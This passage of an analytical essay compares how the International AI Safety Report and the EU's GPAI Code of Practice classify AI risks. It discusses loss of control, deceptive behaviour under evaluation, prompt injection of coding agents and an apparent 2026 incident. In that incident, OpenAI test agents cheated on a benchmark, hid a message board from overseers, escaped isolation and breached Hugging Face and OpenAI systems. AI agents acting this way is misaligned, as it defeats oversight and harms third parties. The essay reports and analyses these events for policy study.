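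Copyright gets only passing mentions. The panel also can't consider military uses of AI, because the General Assembly limited it to non-military matters. The 2025 edition of the Report also left autonomous weapons to other forums. Even together, these two documents contain little about AI in war, including the effects on nuclear deterrence that Zwetsloot and Dafoe used to argue for their category of structure.

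### Dobbe's criticism: a safe model is not a safe system

A week after the 2025 edition came out, Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology published *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), which objected to the edition's whole approach to safety. Dobbe draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that studies how accidents arise from the interaction of equipment, people and organisations. Its central idea, which Dobbe takes from the engineer Nancy Leveson, is that safety is a property of a whole system, so nobody can establish that a model is safe by examining the model alone.

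Dobbe argues that the Report confuses safety with reliability, which is how consistently a component does its job. Facial recognition that never makes a mistake could still be dangerous, because it could help a government persecute a minority more efficiently. A system can also be safe even if one of its components is unreliable. Weather forecasts for aircraft are sometimes wrong, but flying remains safe because pilots receive updated measurements and train for sudden changes.

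He also objects to the phrase "unintended harm", which the Report uses to explain malfunctions. The phrase refers to the user's intentions, but ordinary users can't be expected to spot the faults in an AI system, while its developer often knows about them. If a company knows that its chatbot invents medical facts, harm to patients is foreseeable. Dobbe worries that calling such harm unintended shifts responsibility from the company to people who had little chance of preventing it.

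A similar dispute arose on the forum LessWrong, under the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. One commenter read the post as arguing that much of the danger could come from negligence, which lies between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. His example shows that calling a failure a malfunction doesn't have to excuse anyone. Still, the malfunction class doesn't distinguish a failure that nobody could have foreseen from one that the developer knew about and ignored, a difference that would matter a great deal in court.

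Dobbe's remaining complaint about the list is that the 2025 edition doesn't explain how it chose the risks or whether the list is complete. The 2026 edition partly answers this by saying that it selects emerging risks, although it applies that criterion loosely.

### Testing the criticism on market concentration

The risk from market concentration is a good test of Dobbe's argument. One bug could disrupt many hospitals and banks at once because they rely on the same few AI systems. Bengio included this risk in both the interim report and the 2025 edition.

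Making individual AI systems reliable isn't enough to prevent widespread outages. Suppose that 100 hospitals each use an AI system that fails on one day in a thousand. If they use 100 different systems that fail independently, five or more will fail on the same day about once in 40,000 years. If they all use the same system, all 100 hospitals will lose it on the same day about once every three years, even though each hospital's system is as reliable as before. Making the shared system twice as reliable would only lengthen the interval between these outages to five or six years.

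A developer who tested the shared model would learn how often it failed but not how many hospitals depended on it. The danger is a property of the whole arrangement, as Dobbe claims, and the most useful remedies are also outside the model. Hospitals could keep a second system or paper records, and the ministry could spread its contracts among suppliers.

The market is already concentrated enough to make this a reasonable concern. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the three largest providers together have over 60% of the market for AI models used in other businesses' software. At each of several earlier steps in the supply chain, including the design of AI chips, a single company has at least 80% of the world market. Market share is only a rough guide to the risk of simultaneous failure, because one provider may run several models that fail at different times,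 and two providers may rent the same data centre.

The example supports Dobbe's point about reliability, but it also counts against part of his criticism. The 2025 edition's systemic class includes a risk that no examination of a single model would reveal. The edition treats remedies much more narrowly. Its chapter on risk management is devoted to technical approaches, such as training and monitoring models, which are little help to a country that has bought the same model for every hospital.

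The 2026 International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) added a section on societal resilience, which includes strengthening critical infrastructure so that it can absorb shocks and recover. This is one kind of remedy for the risk from market concentration, but unfortunately the 2026 edition no longer includes the 2025 edition's entry on that risk.

Malicious use provides the best reply to Dobbe. System safety works well when somebody is in charge of the system, as when an airline retrains its pilots or a hospital changes its procedures. But someone trying to make a pathogen in his garage isn't part of any organisation that a safety engineer could redesign, and he won't follow a protocol. The model is one of the few points at which anyone can stop him, so it makes sense to study what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. The same model may also serve thousands of businesses its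 developer has never heard of. No one can analyse all of those settings in advance, but a dangerous capability will be present in every one.

Dobbe would probably answer that this is a reason to avoid general-purpose AI in safety-critical work. He calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron and suggests that simpler, specialised systems will often be better. That may be good advice for a hospital, but it doesn't help much with the chatbots that more than a billion people already use every week.

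Dobbe's objections don't favour the Code's list either. While the Code was in draft, he criticised the splitting of technical and non-technical measures between working groups. His view has since gained some support. He was an informal reviewer of the Report's 2026 edition, and Shalaleh Rismani, who has written with him on system safety, was one of its core writers. The UN panel now holds that evaluators must assess the whole deployed system, including its tools, environment and users, and not just the model.

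### What the classes hide

Most obviously, the three classes hide differences in severity. The Report's class of malfunctions includes both a chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours for a museum and an AI system that escapes human control, which some researchers fear could lead to human extinction. A finance minister who asked how much to spend on preventing malfunctions therefore could not get a sensible answer.

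The difference also affects how engineers should work. The developer of the museum chatbot can release it with a few errors, wait for complaints and correct it. Bengio describes loss of control as a situation with no clear path to regaining control, so developers can't rely on learning from their mistakes. Research on explaining a model's decisions may help with both problems, but it would be reckless to accept the chatbot's error rate in a system that could escape human control.

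The classes also fit poorly when a harm comes about in several ways at once. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites tests in which attackers hid instructions in documents and code that widely used AI coding agents would read, and got the agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. The attacker is malicious, the agent fails by following an outsider's instructions, and one trick could work against many companies because they use the same few agents. An official who classed this as a cyberattack might look only for better ways to catch the attackers, even though making agents ignore instructions in other people's documents would stop the attack regardless of who tried it.

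## The case for a short list of severe risks

The case for the Code's four specified risks is practical. A company can only carry out a duty to assess risks before release if it knows what to look for, and the AI Office can only check the work if there is something definite to check. The Report's "malfunctions" class covers everything from getting a museum's opening hours wrong to escaping human control, and no set of tests could deal with all of it. A company can test for something more specific, such as whether a model breaks into a computer network without help.

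### Risks that a company can test for

For each of the four specified risks, a signatory has to define tiers, which are levels of risk described in terms of what a model can do. Measure 4.1 of the Code by Samwald and colleagues requires the tiers to be measurable and at least one to be a level the model has not yet reached. The signatory also describes in advance which safeguards it would need at each tier.

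The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald et al., 2025) includes an example of a risk tier for cyber offence. The tier describes a model that can fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at a cost no higher than that of human experts. The example was meant only to illustrate the format, but a tester could apply it by running a model against a simulated network, seeing how far it gets, and comparing the cost with the wages of a human team.

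A tier for unemployment is much harder to write. Suppose a company promised never to release a model that would put 2% of Europe's office workers out of work. Whether a model does that depends on wages, employment law, rival products and how fast firms reorganise, and no laboratory test measures those things. Stakeholders told the drafters that outcomes such as widespread economic damage are harder to predict than capabilities, so the third draft required companies to forecast only dangerous capabilities.

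The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) lists three practical considerations behind its choice of risks: whether major international frameworks recognised the risk, whether the model's developer could meaningfully assess it, and whether anyone had already shown that aspects of it could be assessed. The draft names four such frameworks, including the interim edition of the Report, so the Report had at least a small part in shaping the Code's list.

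The last consideration favours risks that AI companies were already studying. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that took part in the drafting, argues in *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that the Code effectively formalises the companies' existing practices, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. This made the Code easier to apply from the start, but a risk that no company had tested was less likely to be listed.

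### Why only risks at the frontier count

The AI Act also gives a legal reason for a short list. Under Article 3(65), a risk is systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. This makes some sense, because keeping a new model off the market will hardly prevent a harm that anyone can already cause with last year's free model. It could matter enormously, though, if the new model is the first that could guide a novice through making a pathogen.

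Appendix 1.2 of the Code turns the definition into a set of tests. Three characteristics are essential, and they are simply the Act's own three conditions, starting with the link to frontier capabilities. Samwald and colleagues then list six "contributing" characteristics:

- The risk increases with a model's capabilities, or may emerge at the frontier.
- It increases with the model's reach.
- The harm can arrive quickly, possibly before anyone can respond.
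- It can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions.
- It is difficult or impossible to reverse.
- A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

A risk doesn't need any particular one of these six, and the appendix gives no rule for weighing them against each other.

An engineered pathogen has nearly all the features of a severe risk. One person could release it, it could spread through several cities before doctors identified it, and nobody could recall it. A biased model that landlords use to choose tenants also does more harm as more landlords use it, and the harm may be lasting for a family that loses a flat, but a court can award compensation and the landlords can stop using the model.

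The comparison explains why the drafters wanted assessment before release. Much of the law on dangerous products relies on complaints, lawsuits and recalls. These work well enough when people notice a harm in time and can at least partly repair it, but they are of little use in a pandemic.

The number of companies matters too. In their statement on the Future of Life Institute's page, the chairs and vice-chairs say they assume about 5 to 15 providers because the Act focuses on the most advanced models. Each risk on the list requires a lot of work, including scenarios, state-of-the-art tests by qualified staff, and estimates of how likely and severe the harm is. A university spin-off probably can't afford this work as a company that spends billions on training models can.

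The second draft contained a warning that the Code might need significant changes if many more providers fell under it. By July 2025 the chairs were asking the Commission to prevent such an increase, for instance by updating the compute threshold or giving companies a quick way to contest their classification. They also wanted the Commission to state clearly that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, Hugging Face, which runs a large platform for sharing AI models, describes the selected risks as "set to exclude smaller actors and researchers" from developing the technology. How serious this problem is depends largely on whether the Commission does what the chairs asked.

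### From six risks to four

The Code's list of risks got shorter over four months and then stayed the same length. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2025) dates the Code's first draft to 14 November 2024. The second followed on 19 December, according to the European Commission, and the third on 11 March 2025.

| Version | Risks every signatory had to assess | Place of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
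| First draft, November 2024 | CBRN; cyber offence; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | On the main list |
| Second draft, December 2024 | CBRN; cyber offence; loss of human oversight; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | On the main list |
| Third draft, March 2025 | CBRN; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation | On a second list, "for potential consideration" |
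| Final text, July 2025 | CBRN; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation | An example in a compulsory search for other risks |

In December the drafters merged automated AI research into loss of human oversight, which regained its old name in March. In March they also removed discrimination from the main list, where it was the only risk to fundamental rights that had ever had its own entry. Privacy was on the secondary list from the beginning, and in November the drafters were still asking participants how to deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin therefore simplifies a little when it writes that the initial drafts included infringement of fundamental rights as such.

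Many other risks were candidates for the list. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Risto Uuk and colleagues reviewed the academic literature and identified 13 categories of risk, including environmental harm, structural discrimination, governance failures, and loss of control. A literature review can be broad because nobody has to test a model against every category before releasing it. The second draft's secondary list included risks to economic stability and human agency, surveillance, and single points of failure where whole systems rely on a few models.

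Discrimination was still on the list in December after the drafters had applied their three practical considerations, so the need for testable risks doesn't explain why they later dropped it. In March they explained that they had sharpened the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. Most of the argument that followed was about how strictly to read "specific".

### The objection from rights groups and legislators

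Some critics objected to the list even when it included discrimination. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a civil liberties group, complained that the Code's first draft neglected documented, current risks to fundamental rights in favour of "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood". It also predicted that companies would prioritise whatever the Code named. Cyber offence is no longer theoretical, so the first complaint is now weaker there. The prediction is plausible whichever risks the Code names, since a compliance team with a deadline will naturally start with the items it can't avoid.

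The third draft provoked a much stronger reaction. On 25 March 2025, eight people who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. Fortune (2025) published the letter in full. The signatories, who included the Parliament's lead negotiator Brando Benifei and the former Spanish minister Carme Artigas, wrote that narrowing an agreed law through a code of practice was "dangerous, undemocratic" and created legal uncertainty. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the Parliament who also signed, wrote on social media that "fundamental rights and democracy are not voluntary", as quoted in DutchNews' *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations* (2025).

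Their legal argument is that the drafters were wrong to use capability to filter risks as well as models. On their reading, capability mainly determines which models fall under the heavier duties. Once a model falls under them, its developer must assess every systemic risk it poses to health, safety, fundamental rights or society, including risks that don't come from its most advanced abilities.

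CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) makes the same objection and adds that recital 110 of the Act mentions harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy.

The wording of Article 3(65) weakens this argument, because it defines systemic risk as "a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk itself must be specific to those capabilities, so it isn't enough for the model to have them. The legislators presumably know what they meant, but the text they passed is narrower than their account of it, and a recital can help to interpret an article but can't replace it. The drafters' reading seems more natural to me, although it gives the recital's mention of discrimination very little effect, and a court might disagree.

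CDT's second argument is that discrimination passes the drafters' own test. It cites research on African-American English in which larger models understood the dialect better but could also be more prejudiced against it. This is evidence against the assumption that bias fades as models improve. It doesn't quite show that the risk is specific to the frontier, because a smaller model with less prejudice can still discriminate. The finding supports one of the final Code's contributing characteristics (the risk increases with capabilities) more clearly than the essential one.

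CDT also argued that the draft was out of step with international practice, since the 2025 edition of the Report counts privacy and the environment as systemic risks. This argument is weaker, because the Report uses "systemic" in a different sense. CDT also wrongly wrote that the third draft omitted the environment altogether, when it is among the examples on the second list.

Other critics focused on particular victims. In the joint letter *Civil society's urgent warning* (5Rights Foundation, 2025), civil society participants in the drafting objected to the "downgrading" of risks from child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, and of risks to fundamental rights. Lazaro Cabrera, Harris and Caroli wrote in *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* that the draft relied on "faulty logic" that dramatically limited what developers would have to do about human rights. Two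 of them belonged to the working group on the Code, and Caroli had helped write the AI Act while on the Parliament's staff.

Benifei told Fortune that the political climate may have contributed to the change. He could be right, since the drafters faced heavy lobbying. But their published reason for the change was legal, and it can be judged on its merits.

### Who should deal with discrimination?

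The drafters stressed in the third draft that they took the omitted risks seriously but had found them "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". The other laws they named were the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act, which covers very large technology firms.

Gilbert + Tobin reports a related explanation, which is that developers know nothing about many uses of their general-purpose models, so responsibility for applications that infringe human rights should lie with downstream providers, the businesses that build products on the models.

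Hiring software shows the appeal of a short list. The firm that builds the tool decides what the model should look for in a CV, what score an applicant needs to pass, and whether a person reviews the rejections. The employer knows who applied and who got the job, so it can check whether women are rejected more often than equally qualified men. The company that trained the underlying model usually sees neither the tool's settings nor the hiring data, and it would struggle to assess the risk of discrimination by testing the model alone.

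But the bias may also be in the model itself. Gaia Marcus, director of the British research body the Ada Lovelace Institute, described general-purpose models as "the engines powering countless downstream applications". If a thousand firms build hiring tools on a model that underrates women's CVs, each has to discover the same fault, and few can retrain the model. CDT pointed out that the firms would have little information to help them find the fault, because the third draft required developers to share only minimal details of the training data with them.

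CDT also reviewed the other laws. Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to AI systems in its high-risk categories, so they may not cover a product outside those categories, even if it runs on one of the most powerful models. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act applies to designated "gatekeepers" and requires no assessment of fundamental rights. How data protection law applies to models was still under discussion, with regulators deciding case by case whether a model counted as anonymous.

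This is a good reason to doubt that other laws cover everything the drafters left to them, but the gaps don't necessarily belong in a duty about frontier capabilities. Legislators could instead extend the rules for high-risk systems or require developers to give hiring firms better information about bias. Either change would help with weaker models too.

The downstream reply is least convincing for sexual images of children. A developer can keep such material out of its training data and stop its model from producing more, while a small business that licenses the model can do much less. But people can also make these images with cheap tools that are far less advanced than frontier models, so it is hard to show that the risk passes the Act's first test. Developers can therefore be well placed to prevent a harm that falls outside the duty the Code was written to explain.

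### The open route to other risks

The drafters changed course after the protests, though they didn't put discrimination back on the main list. In the third draft, a company had to select other risks only where it could reasonably foresee that its model would pose them and they were specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The final text requires every signatory to carry out a search. Measure 2.1 sets out the steps:

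1. The company compiles a list of risks that could stem from its model and be systemic. It works from the five types in Appendix 1.1, which are risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It also has to take into account serious incidents, near misses and what it knows about similar models.
2. It analyses each risk, using the characteristics in Appendix 1.2 and the possible sources in Appendix 1.3.
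3. It decides which of the risks are systemic.

Appendix 1.1 includes examples that the company must draw on in the first step. They include discrimination, privacy, the environment and sexual abuse material, which were also on the second list in March. The drafters added public mental health, economic security and the concentration of power.

The reception was warmer. ALLAI wrote that the final text "no longer treats fundamental rights risks as secondary". Benifei, whose name came first on the March letter, and his colleague Michael McNamara welcomed the Code. According to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*, they said it balanced industry's concerns with civil society's demands, including on fundamental rights. Gilbert + Tobin described the drafters as trying to "split the difference", which seems about right.

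Once a company decides that a risk it found in its own search is systemic, it has to do most of what it would do for a specified risk. It must write scenarios, run tests, estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and hold the model back if the risk isn't acceptable. In principle, the risk of discrimination could therefore stop a release, just as the risk of a biological weapon could.

The main difference comes earlier, in the third step. A company can't decide that cyber offence is irrelevant, because the Code already designates it as a systemic risk. For discrimination, the company decides for itself whether the risk is systemic. Its staff might list discrimination as a possible risk, record that millions of people use the model, and then observe that older models discriminate at least as much. They would conclude that the risk isn't specific to frontier models and end the process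 there. That conclusion may be correct under the drafters' own reading of the Act.

A smaller difference is that Measure 4.1 requires a company to define measurable tiers for all four specified risks, but lets it use different criteria for other risks if tiers aren't suitable. A company that uses different criteria also doesn't have to estimate when its models will reach the next tier. This flexibility is reasonable, because it would be hard to define a tier for something like trust in elections, but it gives the AI Office less to hold the company to.

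Before putting a model on the market, the company has to send the AI Office a Model Report. Under Measure 7.3, the report has to describe how the company looked for other risks. If it had forty pages on cyberattacks and one paragraph on fundamental rights, an official could ask why. But Measure 7.3 doesn't expressly require a reason for each risk that the company considered and rejected, and the public may see only a summary of the report. The open route therefore obliges a company to look for other risks but leaves it a lot of room to conclude that there aren't any. How much room will depend on how hard the AI Office challenges those conclusions.

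ALLAI has a more basic objection, which applies to both specified and unspecified risks. It holds that no systemic risk is acceptable, and that commercial companies should certainly not decide whether one is. Taken literally, the first claim would keep nearly every frontier model off the market, because no test can reduce the risk of a cyberattack to zero. The second claim is harder to answer, because a company that has spent heavily on training a model is using criteria it wrote itself to judge whether the model is too dangerous to sell.

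### What the four names leave out

The Code's list leaves out how the harms would happen. The first draft gave companies more guidance on this through a set of dimensions for describing each risk, including whether it is intentional and who drives it (a state, a group, an individual, an autonomous AI agent or nobody in particular). Those two dimensions came close to building the Report's distinction between malicious use and malfunction into the Code. By December, the drafters had dropped both, kept speed, and added irreversibility and the power of small groups to do great harm.

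Under Measure 2.2 of the final text, a company writes scenarios in whatever number and level of detail is "appropriate". A security team used to thinking about hackers might write five scenarios about criminals who misuse the model and none about an agent that breaks into a network by itself. The team wouldn't be able to tell from the heading "cyber offence" that anything was missing.

Widespread ordinary harm is also easy to miss. Suppose people ask a chatbot ten million medical questions a day, and it gives a dangerous answer to one in 100,000. That makes 100 dangerous answers a day, or 36,500 a year, and hardly any would make the news. The company might list this under risks to public health. It could then point out that its previous model made the same mistake twice as often. That is a good reason to release the new model, but also a reason to conclude that the risk isn't specific to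 frontier models.

Gradual changes in society fit the procedure worst, because the Code assesses each model separately. Suppose that over ten years most people come to rely on AI assistants for news, voting and career decisions. Five companies share the market, and each releases a slightly better model every few months. Each could truthfully report that its next release would make almost no difference. More careful testing wouldn't help, because the change comes from all the releases together.

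Some concerns of this kind were in the early drafts. In November 2024 the entry on persuasion and manipulation still covered loss of trust in the media and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge". A month later the drafters had rewritten it around election interference and coordinated campaigns. Human agency was on the secondary list in December but had disappeared from the examples by March. Companies may still raise it under risks to society as a whole, but nothing in the Code prompts them to. By contrast, Bengio and colleagues gave human autonomy its own entry in the 2026 edition of the Report.

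## Whether loss of control is a malfunction

Loss of control is on both lists, and both full editions of the Report class it as a malfunction. But the 2025 edition describes three kinds of loss of control, and only one is plainly a malfunction.

### Three kinds under one heading

Bengio distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In the active kind, an AI system undermines people's control, for instance by hiding what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down. It may do this because somebody designed or instructed it to, or without anybody wanting it to. In the passive kind, people hand over important decisions to a system and then stop checking them, either because the decisions are too fast and complicated to follow or because people have come to trust the system.

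Suppose an AI system runs a country's electricity grid, and its operators can no longer take over. The system may have learned in training that interruptions lowered its score, and now blocks shutdown commands. An employee who wanted to cause a blackout may have told it to ignore everyone else. Or the grid company may have given the system more and more of the work over fifteen years, until the last engineers who could run the grid by hand retired.

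The system that blocks commands because of its training has malfunctioned. The employee's sabotage is malicious use, because a user deliberately caused the harm. When the engineers retire, nobody means any harm and the system works as intended, so the result looks much more like one of the Report's systemic risks. Bengio adds that competition can push companies and governments to delegate more than they otherwise would, and repairing the AI system would not remove that pressure.

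Even "malicious" is an awkward word for some deliberate cases. Bengio quotes a founding figure of modern machine learning who thinks "we should not resist succession" by AI. Someone who gave up control for that reason might believe they were doing good. A government that wanted a system its enemies couldn't switch off might end up unable to switch it off itself.

The Code's definition applies when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, regardless of who is to blame, so it covers both the badly trained grid system and the sabotaged one. The drafters' examples of possible origins, such as deception and power-seeking, tend to involve systems that resist control, but the definition isn't limited to such systems. The case of the retired engineers is less clear. The grid company could still switch the system off if it accepted a national blackout, and people could reasonably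 disagree about whether that counts as being able to shut it down.

The Code's definition is also easier to meet. The International AI Safety Report limits "loss of control" to scenarios with no clear path to regaining it. The Code's definition covers a model that its developer can't reliably stop today, even if the developer expects to fix the problem next week.

### A defect to repair?

The word "malfunction" suggests a defect that engineers can find and fix. This describes unreliable answers fairly well, because if a model gets drug doses wrong, a more capable model will usually get fewer wrong.

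Loss of control may instead become more likely as models improve. The main concern is misalignment, a system's tendency to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with what people intend. Bengio and colleagues report early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to discover unwanted behaviour that their training rewards by mistake. But the evidence is mixed. Bengio noted in 2025 that training on human feedback had substantially reduced some kinds of misalignment, such as offensive output.

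In one experiment that Bengio describes, people under time pressure rated a system's summaries of texts. The system learned to write summaries that were increasingly convincing but false, with invented quotations that the raters took for real. It is a little odd to call this a malfunction, because the training rewarded summaries that the raters liked and the system became good at producing them.

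A misaligned system might also behave well only when someone is checking. Bengio compares this to a dog that is scolded for jumping on the sofa and learns to stay off it only when its owner is home. A mechanic can find a worn brake pad because the pad is just as worn during the inspection, but a system that can tell a test from real use may not show its fault during the test.

Some researchers argue on mathematical grounds that a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goal would tend to resist control, because most goals are harder to achieve reliably if an overseer can interfere. A system whose only goal was to fetch coffee would have a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it couldn't fetch coffee afterwards. If this is right, a system needs no fault beyond the wrong goal to resist shutdown. But Bengio points out that some of the key mathematical models rest on the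 false assumption that a system is equally likely to generalise from its training in any possible way. They also rely on the idea of a system's "goals", which nobody can observe directly in a general-purpose AI model.

The label "malfunction" could affect who works on loss of control. An official in charge of malfunctions would naturally call engineers, who might never ask which employees could give a powerful system secret instructions. Bengio reports little work on safeguards against deliberate loss of control, and particularly little study of passive loss of control. This neglect is older than the Report, so the Report's heading can't have caused it, but the heading doesn't help to correct it.

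Still, there are sensible reasons for the Report's choice. Most research on loss of control concerns systems that resist control without anyone intending it, and the Report had to put the topic somewhere. Sabotaged and misaligned systems would need similar capabilities to escape control, and close monitoring could catch either. Splitting the topic among three chapters would have made this overlap harder to see.

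### Cyber skill and persuasion as ingredients

The International AI Safety Report lists ten capabilities that, in certain combinations, could enable an AI system to undermine human control. They include deception, carrying out long plans without help, making copies of itself and developing other AI systems. The list also includes persuasion and offensive cyber skill, the abilities behind two of the Code's other specified risks, harmful manipulation and cyber offence.

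Persuasion and hacking skills could contribute to loss of control. A system that resisted shutdown might persuade an employee to leave it running, or break into another company's servers and copy itself there. A company that tests its model's hacking skills for the Code's cyber offence risk therefore also learns something about loss of control.

Safeguards against cyber offence don't always protect against loss of control. A filter that refuses criminals' requests for help with an attack reduces the risk of cyber offence, but the model can still hack. If an AI agent attacks a network during some other task, there is no criminal request for the filter to refuse. Removing the model's hacking ability would reduce both risks, but would also make the model less useful to people who defend networks.

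Capabilities alone aren't enough for loss of control. A system would also have to use them against its overseers, and experts don't agree on which combination of capabilities would be sufficient. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues give more weight to where a system operates, including how critical the systems around it are, what it can access and what it is permitted to do. A system that is very good at hacking but can only answer questions about museum opening hours has few opportunities to escape control.

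### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. No person ordered this cyber-attack, which makes it an unusually good test of the two lists.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to attack software and retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model for internal use, comparable in scale to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was mainly responsible. OpenAI had left off some of the safeguards that its customers' versions have, to measure the models' full hacking ability. It intended the agents to work without internet access and, in most cases, without contact with each other.

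The trouble began two months before the breach:

- 12 May: During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents. Such notes grow into an improvised message board.
- 26 May: An agent reaches the internet. Around this time, one of OpenAI's teams notices an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access, but the people who later handle the incident don't learn how serious it is.
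- 27 June: A monitoring tool raises an alert. As Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, staff trace it to agents using the message board but decide that the evaluation can go on.
- 4 to 8 July: The agents' activity causes an outage. OpenAI rebuilds the affected system, which also wipes the message board, and resumes testing. The agents regain internet access and set up a new board.
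- 10 to 13 July: The agents find exposed passwords and keys of Hugging Face users and break into the company's systems.
- 13 to 19 July: The agents attack OpenAI's own network and gain full control of a research cluster.
- 19 to 21 July: Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the test runs. It discovers the link to Hugging Face and makes its role public.

The agents were mostly looking for answers to the test. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved any of a set of 198 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board during the incident were among these. Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but they kept going because they had read that the test also checked whether the model had found the answer in the intended way. OpenAI's own version didn't check this, so the attack on Hugging Face didn't raise their scores.

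OpenAI quotes text that the agents produced while working. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but then mentioned its goal. A second stopped because it recognised that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure, then resumed after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part, and one of them called the activity on the board "clearly unethical".

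The damage was limited. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and several credentials. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which it published before OpenAI came forward.

### Where the breach belongs

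Hugging Face first took the breach for malicious use. It knew AI agents had carried out the attack, but it assumed an attacker was behind them, using either an open-weight model or a commercial one whose safeguards the attacker had bypassed. It reported the breach to law enforcement.

Safeguards against malicious use then hindered the victim's investigation. Hugging Face wanted to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the records were full of real attack commands, and the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face had to use an open-weight model instead. The agents that carried out the attack, by contrast, were running with fewer safeguards than usual.

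Once OpenAI came forward, the breach no longer fitted the category of malicious use. OpenAI had asked its models to attack software inside a test, but it hadn't asked them to attack Hugging Face. The usual safeguards against misuse by customers would not have helped, because the user was the developer. In the Report's terms the breach was a malfunction, although the Report lists cyberattacks under malicious use. The OECD's incident monitor combined the two categories. An AI-generated explanation in its entry, *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), attributes the breach to the agent's "malfunction and unauthorized use".

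The Code handles this part better, because a company can assess such a breach under both "cyber offence" and "loss of control" without first deciding whether anyone meant it to happen. This helps during an investigation, when the cause may be unknown. But the company still couldn't tell from those headings whether to improve the training, the isolation of the test or the staff's response to alerts.

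Whether the breach was a loss of control depends on the definition. It wasn't one under the 2025 Report's definition, because OpenAI regained control by stopping the test runs. It probably was one for a time under the Code's definition, since OpenAI could shut the agents down but couldn't reliably direct them. The UN's scientific panel has a definition close to the Code's, in which humans can't reliably "direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system, and OpenAI had clearly failed to constrain its agents.

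### The UN panel's conclusions

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the breach on 21 September 2026. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio names three conditions for losing control of an AI system. Its goal has to conflict with what people intend, it has to be capable enough to act on that goal, and its surroundings have to give it the chance. He argues that all three came together in a real system that summer.

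The panel's "default interpretation" of the events is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards aren't keeping pace with capabilities. It also offers a more serious interpretation, that companies' current training methods may produce agents that develop their own goals, break safety rules they have understood and hide what they are doing. In that case, safeguards that work today might fail against agents that can understand and plan around them.

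The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's summary page, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, says the brief doesn't estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen. The brief also doesn't treat OpenAI's success in stopping the agents as proof that people will be able to stop more capable ones.

The official assessment changed a great deal in twenty months. In January 2025, Bengio wrote that existing AI systems were "not capable of undermining human control" and that experts agreed. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote more cautiously that current systems posed no "immediate" loss of control risks, although the relevant capabilities had improved in tests. By September, the panel found no assurance that people can reliably control AI agents even now.

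The change comes partly from how control is defined. The 2025 statement could still be true of the most severe scenarios, because nothing in July suggested that OpenAI's agents could have stopped the company from shutting them down. But Bengio also defined control as the ability to oversee a system and to adjust or halt unwanted behaviour, and agents that spent weeks getting around their restrictions did undermine control in that sense. The models had also improved, and at least in offensive cyber skill they were far beyond anything available in 2024.

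According to The News International's *UN experts say AI safety is ‘unravelling’* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported cases besides this breach since the start of the year in which their AI systems behaved in unintended ways during testing, so far without serious consequences. In the press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, Bengio argues that the breach raises serious questions about how companies train AI agents because it wasn't the first sign of misaligned goals.

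### The case for blaming poor security

Many people think the breach reflects more on OpenAI than on its agents. In the opinion piece *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the system "did exactly what it was built to do". OpenAI gave the agents a fixed goal and tasks they couldn't solve legitimately, and didn't enforce its rules, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. Tucker and colleagues think that treating the breach as a failure of the model shifts blame away from the company that built and ran it. In 2025, Dobbe made a similar complaint about the Report's phrase "unintended harm".

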